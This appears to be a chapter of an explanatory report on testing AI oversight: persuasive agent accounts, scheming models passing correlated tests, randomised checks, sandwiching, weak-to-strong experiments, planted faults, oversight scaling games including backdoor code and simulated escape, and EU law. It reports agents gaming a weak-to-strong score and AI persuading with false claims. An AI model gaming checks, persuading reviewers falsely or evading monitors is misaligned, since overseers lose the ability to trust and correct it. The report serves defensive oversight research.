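Reviewers often read an agent's explanation of what it did, and AI systems have become very good at persuading people in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

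In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and rated it again. On a 100-point scale, AI shifted their views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and been paid for about eight hours of preparation.

The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

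The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It averaged 294 words per message and wrote them almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

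Those claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims they had read was almost unrelated to whether they thought the other side had made things up.

The experiments measured opinions and donations, so they don't show how often a persuasive account would change a reviewer's verdict. She also has some protection that the participants lacked, because she can check an agent's claims against a log. But checking 37 claims at half a minute each would take over 18 minutes, and she has only three minutes. If she samples a few claims and they are true, she may trust the rest more than she should.

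The shift in opinion the AI produced also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. That fading does little to protect monitoring, because a reviewer gives her verdict within minutes and the agent may act on it at once.

### When AI systems produce the safety evidence

Faults that reviewers miss could do the most damage in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers hope to automate much of this research and have each generation of agents help show that the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

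Much of the research depends on judgements that people tend to get wrong and that have no clear test of success, such as whether a model that behaves well in an artificial test will also behave well in real use. Training agents on human approval of these judgements would concentrate the agents' errors where human reviewers are weakest.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might choose a file name that lets the model detect that it is being tested. Reviewers' experience with their colleagues' mistakes may not help them catch this kind of error.

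People may be unable to evaluate some future arguments, which could rely on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns an AI system has learned from more data than anyone could read. A reviewer might confirm that each experiment ran correctly but not be able to tell whether the conclusion follows.

The last problem is the shared assumptions that make safety evidence hard to combine. Automation makes it worse, because copies of the same agent share their training. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. It takes ten tests. An honest model passes all of them, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten:

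chance of scheming = (0.2 × 0.5^10) / (0.2 × 0.5^10 + 0.8) ≈ 1 in 4,100

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model passes every one. Its chance of passing all ten is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10, or about 10%, and the chance that the model is scheming is about 1 in 41. That is a hundred times as high as before, even though a reviewer who checked each test alone would find no error. Adding a thousand tests of the same kind would hardly change the figure, but adding one that doesn't depend on the assumption would halve it.

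Human researchers share assumptions too. Physicists long believed that an ether carried light, until experiments forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on such correction, because they might discover the error only after releasing a dangerous system.

They argue this without measuring how often reviewers miss errors in AI research. Automated research may also work well where success is easier to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. It acknowledges that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that the methods might harm abilities it didn't measure.

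### Keep some monitors out of training

If a monitor has no influence on training, training can't directly select for the faults the monitor misses. A company can use such a monitor to decide whether to release or keep an agent, but not to reward the agent. A company that rents its agent can likewise withhold some reviewers' verdicts from the feedback it sends to the supplier.

The drawback is that developers can't train directly on the faults this monitor finds. They have to look for the cause, which is slower than penalising the agent until the alarms stop. They may also be tempted to keep producing new versions until one passes. If every version is unsafe and the monitor rejects 90% of unsafe versions, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten will pass, assuming the results are independent. The company should therefore limit the number of attempts and record all of them.

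The separate monitor also has to differ from whatever provides the reward. If both are copies of the same language model, an agent trained to satisfy one will probably satisfy the other. Because OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to graders, a company should use software to check what its graders receive instead of relying on a written policy.

### Vary the checks

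An agent that always faces the same checks can get full reward despite a fault that none of them covers. Suppose a company has 20 checks but can apply only three to each run, and only one check would reveal a certain fault. If the company always uses the same three, it will probably never find the fault. If it chooses three at random for each run, it has a 15% chance of finding it in any one run and a 96% chance over 20 runs.

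Random checks also make the fault less rewarding. If sound work always passes and each round of training follows the selection formula, the ratio of faulty to sound work falls by about 15% per round. After 20 rounds, it would be about 4% of its original value.

The case for varying the checks rests on this arithmetic, not on an experiment, but the study by Wen and colleagues shows why varying them could help. Reviewers in the study wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, such as very large numbers. A varied set of tests would include some of these inputs.

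The main drawback of random checks is that results become harder to compare, because two agents may have faced different checks. The company can keep a few checks the same for comparison and vary the others. Random checks also protect poorly against irreversible actions, since a given fault still has an 85% chance of getting through on any one run. They also can't catch a fault that all 20 checks miss.

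### Check what happened afterward

A customer receiving the wrong refund is evidence of a fault, even if the code looked good to the reviewer. *RLHS* (2025) tested the value of waiting for such evidence, using a language model in place of human raters. One model was trained on the rater's immediate ratings, and another on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. When people used both models in a marketplace, the one trained on immediate ratings scored slightly higher for immediate satisfaction. But satisfaction with it fell sharply once people learned the outcome, and the model trained on hindsight ratings helped them more.

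The company can do something similar by checking a random sample of approved work a month later against payment records, complaints and repairs. After the five rounds of training in the first example, about 9% of the approved pieces of code have a hidden fault. A sample of 50 would include about four or five faulty pieces, which the check could find if the faults show within a month.

By then, though, customers may already have lost money. Some faults, such as an unexploited security hole, may not show for years. Outcome records can also mislead when the agent influences them, for example by closing complaints itself. Checking outcomes works best for frequent, reversible actions. It doesn't help with the safety assessments that concern Bowkis and colleagues, because waiting for those outcomes is dangerous.

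### Show the evidence and shorten the account

The experiments on persuasion suggest limiting the agent's account to about 50 words. This removes the advantage of volume, and a reviewer has time to check two or three claims. A short account can still mislead her, since the AI limited to short messages was as persuasive as coached debaters.

Raw evidence can mislead her too if the agent chooses it. Some of the models that Wen and colleagues trained supported wrong answers with genuine fragments of the passage, which made the errors harder for people to catch. The company should therefore decide before the run starts which records to show her.

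Reading evidence takes longer than reading a summary. If it adds two minutes per case, reviewing all 1,009 daily flags would take about 84 hours instead of 50, but the 58 flags left after a second monitor would take less than five hours. The short account may also leave out context that would have cleared a harmless run. A reviewer can ask for a longer explanation in those cases.

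## Test the monitoring, and test it again as systems improve

A monitor that works against today's agents may miss more of what next year's agents do wrong. The company's ordinary records won't show this, because they contain only the faults somebody caught, and often nobody can reliably grade the agent's work as a whole. The company can still test its monitoring, because it needs to know the right answer in only some cases. An expert with more time can supply a few such cases, and the company can create others by planting faults, which it knows are there even if nobody else could find them.

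Experts who can only rule out wrong answers, as in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, can still help to estimate roughly how often an AI system is wrong. Suppose each failure of the payment system has four possible causes, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the AI blames the ruled-out cause in 10% of cases, it is probably wrong in about 30%, because the expert will rule out the AI's wrong answer only about a third of the time. The estimated error rate will be too low if experts mostly rule out absurd causes that the AI would never name.

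### Have experts grade what non-experts supervised

Ajeya Cotra proposed a more thorough test, called sandwiching, in 2021. Non-experts supervise an AI system that is better than they are at a task, using any help they like except from experts. When they are satisfied with the system's work, experts grade it. The system's ability lies between those of the two groups, which gives the test its name. If the experts find serious faults, the researchers change how the non-experts supervise and try again. They hope to find a way of supervising that works the first time, so that people can use it on tasks no expert can grade.

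*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the first demonstration, which was run at Anthropic. Five people answered 100 difficult exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. Five others answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too short to read the whole story. Both groups could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. They then answered another 100 questions without it.

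| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals using the model did better than either they or the model did alone. They closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the stories. Some checked whether the model contradicted itself by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new chat. On the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

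These results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task because those two outperformed the model, scoring 84% and 89% alone. The experiment required participants who knew less than the model, but excluding the two makes it harder to notice when the model's help is useless. The experiment also used answer keys instead of experts, and participants saw the correct answer after every question, which reviewers of real agents can't expect. Even with this feedback, participants were overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

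A company can run a small version in which the two groups differ mainly in how much time they have. Its reviewers judge 40 of the agent's runs in three minutes each, and payment specialists then spend a day on each one. This takes the reviewers two hours and the specialists 40 working days, so the test is practical only for a few important kinds of work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) makes a similar comparison for users who can't fully specify or check what they want from a model. It evaluates a method by how close these users' results come to those of expert supervision.

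The company should repeat the test once its reviewers have more experience, since AI assistance stopped helping experienced raters in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Sandwiching stops working when the specialists' judgments become unreliable.

### Let a weak model stand in for people

Researchers can prepare for that situation by replacing the human supervisor with a weak AI model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI in three steps:

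1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, with some mistakes.
2. They trained a much stronger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

The result is the share of the gap that the strong model closed despite its weak teacher:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

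If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

A student can outperform its teacher because it may already know how to do the task, so the teacher's labels only have to show it which task to do. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models when its teacher was only as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. When Burns and colleagues encouraged GPT-4 to stay confident where it disagreed with the teacher, it recovered nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what a reviewer does.

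The analogy with people fails in two ways that could make these results too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so a model that learns from people may copy their mistakes. The strong models in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating weak models. Their training data also included plenty of human text about similar tasks, whereas a superhuman model may have abilities that no training text demonstrates. Burns and colleagues partly answered the second worry with an image model that outperformed its weak teacher, even though its earlier training included no labelled images.

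A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives limits on the student's performance that depend on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher is. It also warns that too much training on weak labels makes the student copy their errors.

In 2026, AI agents raised the score sharply. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning existing methods on chatbot preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production tools, the result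 improved by only half a point, which could have been chance.

The agents also gamed the score. On mathematics, one ignored the teacher and relied on the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. On coding, another ran the programs to see which worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Limiting how often the agents could submit results prevented such tricks only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. A company that lets an agent or a monitor improve itself against a test should expect similar gaming and keep a separate set of cases for the final measurement.

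Weak-to-strong experiments don't involve reviewers, so they can't show how well a company's own reviewers will do. They are more relevant to whether an AI rater could learn from the reviewers' verdicts and become more accurate than the reviewers.

### Send planted faults through the whole chain

To test people and software together, the company can plant faults where the record begins. Planted cases can also keep reviewers alert, but a measurement needs more careful records:

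1. List the kinds of fault that matter, such as leaked data, sabotaged tests and misleading advice.
2. Take real runs that specialists have cleared, and add one fault to each.
3. Put them into the log, so that they pass through the same monitors, routing and review as any other run.
4. Record where each fault gets lost, and how long the reviewers spend on it.
5. Have specialists recheck a sample of the harmless runs that reviewers stopped, and count these false alarms by kind too.
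6. Compare the results with those of the AI monitors alone and of people alone.

Suppose the company plants 100 faults of each kind, with these invented results:

| Kind of fault | Planted | Flagged by both monitors | Recognised by the reviewer | Stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | 100 | 90 | 81 | 78 |
| Sabotaged tests | 100 | 60 | 51 | 50 |
| Misleading advice | 100 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
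| All | 300 | 180 | 144 | 140 |

The overall hit rate of 47% is nearly useless, because it depends on how many faults of each kind the company chose to plant. The separate rows for each kind of fault are more helpful. Of the 100 cases of misleading advice, 30 reached reviewers, who recognised only 12. Even perfect reviewers would have missed the other 70, so the company should improve the monitors for that kind of fault before it retrains the reviewers.

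For the comparison with AI alone, the company can work out what would have happened if it had halted everything that both monitors flagged. It would have stopped all 180 flagged faults instead of 140, but also about 50 harmless actions a day. If the reviewers let 48 of those 50 continue, they save the company a lot of disruption but fail to stop 40 faults. Holding flagged actions until a reviewer decides would stop the four faults that reviewers recognised too late.

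Testing reviewers without AI help, for comparison, takes longer. If the company hides 30 faults among 3,000 ordinary actions, these reviewers need 150 hours to read them all. Hiding 300 faults instead would give a more precise result, but it would make faults unrealistically common and so easier to notice.

The main test needs the same care. If the company plants five faults a day, about three will reach its reviewers, on top of the usual 58 flags, 8 of them harmful. The share of harmful cases rises only from 14% to 18%, but planting all 300 faults takes 60 working days. A company that always plants faults at this rate can use the results it already has.

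Good oversight can also make an agent look better than it is. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) calls this masking, and offers a way to detect when oversight hides an agent's true competence. The company should therefore record the agent's error rate both before and after reviewers correct its work.

### What no misses in 300 cases means

Now suppose the monitoring catches every one of the 300 planted faults. It could still have a true miss rate above zero and have been lucky. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)^300. The largest miss rate that would give a perfect result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

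(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The company can therefore be 95% confident that its monitoring misses no more than about 1% of such faults. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. The table gives the limit for other results.

| Planted cases | No misses | 1 miss | 3 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
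| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

With 100 cases of each kind, the limit for any single kind is 3%, not 1%. At ten harmful actions a day, a 1% miss rate would let one through about every ten days. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need some 3,000 planted cases without a miss, which would take 150 hours to review at three minutes each, plus the time to write them.

Making test cases independent is harder than making many of them. If an engineer writes 30 different faults and makes ten versions of each by changing the file names, the monitor will probably catch all ten versions of a given fault or miss all ten. The 300 cases then provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the limit rises to almost 10%.

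The result also applies only to faults like the planted ones. Engineers plant faults they can think of, but an agent rewarded in training for reviewers' approval may produce mostly faults that reviewers don't think of. It helps to have people outside the monitoring team write some of the test cases and to base others on real incidents.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

A test result describes one agent and one monitor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict what happens as the overseen system gets stronger. They had AI models play games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent, and rated both sides with Elo scores, which come from chess. An overseer's chance of winning is:

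chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score)/400))

Equal scores give 50%. An overseer whose score in the game is 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

Each model had one score as overseer and another as opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which chatbot gave the better answer. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise steadily, and finally level off once it plays as well as possible. Models playing a simple counting game followed this pattern, and straight lines were often enough to describe the four oversight games. Engels and colleagues extended those lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points higher in general ability:

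| Game | The overseer's task | Skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
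| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseers improve, attackers hardly do | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. Success generally falls further as the gap in ability widens.

These estimates already assume the best number of steps in a chain of overseers. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed. If skill in the game rises one for one with general ability on both sides, then for a chain of n steps:

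chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((gap/n − advantage)/400))]^n

The gap is the difference in general ability between the first overseer and the final system. The advantage is how far an overseer's score exceeds that of an equally capable opponent. For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives:

| Steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
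| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain helps when overseers can usually beat opponents of their own ability, because each step is then more likely to succeed. Too many steps lower the overall chance of success again, since any one of them can fail. If overseers have no such advantage, a single step is best but still very unlikely to succeed. In the backdoor game, two steps were best only over a middle range of ability gaps.

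Oversight that is likely to succeed with one generation of AI systems is less likely to succeed with every generation in a row. If it has a 90% chance of success with each new generation and one failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure falls below half by the seventh generation.

The percentages are much less reliable than the general pattern. The 14 models differed by at most 274 points, so the researchers never tested a 400-point gap. In the backdoor games, even the strongest attackers won only about half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, but didn't hide them any better. The researchers also told the models to deceive, which may differ from deception that a model learns in training. They treated the steps of a chain as independent, although a mistake in one step could make the next more likely to fail. No people acted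 as overseers, and all the models are now old.

Later experiments only partly support this picture. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that larger monitors were better at catching models that cheated on mathematics problems, but that stronger cheating models were harder to catch. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), monitors' performance had no detectable link to their general ability, although with nine models, the study could detect only a strong link. On the easiest version of the test, the monitors averaged 60.9% accuracy, while a 20-line program made no mistakes. The same models scored at least 99.7% once the researchers told them what to compare. A company should therefore test a new monitor before assuming it is better than the old one, and check whether clearer instructions or a simple program would be enough.

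The company can also measure how its own hit rate changes as agents improve, by telling three agents of increasing ability to slip the same kinds of fault past its monitoring. If the monitoring catches 95% of the first agent's faults, 90% of the second's and 80% of the third's, the company has good reason to expect a lower rate for the next agent, even if it can't predict the exact figure.

### What EU law requires

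Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Gaube and colleagues explain that the aim is to reduce the risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

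The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate or number of test cases. A company could give a trained employee a stop button and a warning about over-reliance and still miss most harmful cases.

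Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight, and a company could test each one. At the first level, people take over when the system fails, which the company can test with a timed drill. At the second, people detect the system's errors, and the company can measure how often they do so by using cases with planted errors. At the third, people and AI together do better than either alone, so the company has to compare their joint performance with that of people alone and AI alone.

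Setting a single legal limit on miss rates has drawbacks. A rate that is tolerable for a tool that sorts job applications may be intolerable for one that reads brain scans, and companies could choose easy test cases to meet the limit. But if companies measure nothing, a regulator can't distinguish effective oversight from a stop button that nobody presses in time. A regulator could instead ask each company to report its hit and false-alarm rates for each kind of fault, how many test cases it used, and who wrote them.

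### When to test again

The company should retest whenever something changes that could make the old result wrong:

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| The agent has a new version, new tools or wider permissions | The whole chain, including faults that were impossible before |
| A monitor has a new model, new instructions or a new threshold | The monitors, then the reviewers, who will see a different mix of flags |
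| The supplier reveals less of the agent's reasoning | The kinds of fault that monitors found mainly by reading it |
| Reviewers have a new display or new AI help, or have become much more practised | Reviewers with and without the help |
| The agent has trained on reviewers' verdicts | New kinds of fault, because training may have removed the ones reviewers catch |
| The number of flags changes sharply for no known reason | The logging first, then the monitors |
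| A real fault gets through | Many variations of that fault |
| Three months pass without any of these | A mixture of old and new cases |

Small retests can miss a real decline. If the hit rate falls from 90% to 80% between two tests with 100 different cases each, the difference is barely statistically significant. Running the same cases through the old and new monitors gives a more precise comparison. This works less well for reviewers, who may remember the cases.

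The company also has to decide before the test which results would be unacceptable. Bodkin and colleagues point out that techniques for controlling untrusted AI agents don't indicate when the risks of automated AI research have become too great. If a company sets its limit after seeing the result, it will be tempted to choose one that the new agent already meets. Until the retest is done, the new agent can work in a sandbox, or a person can approve each of its irreversible actions.
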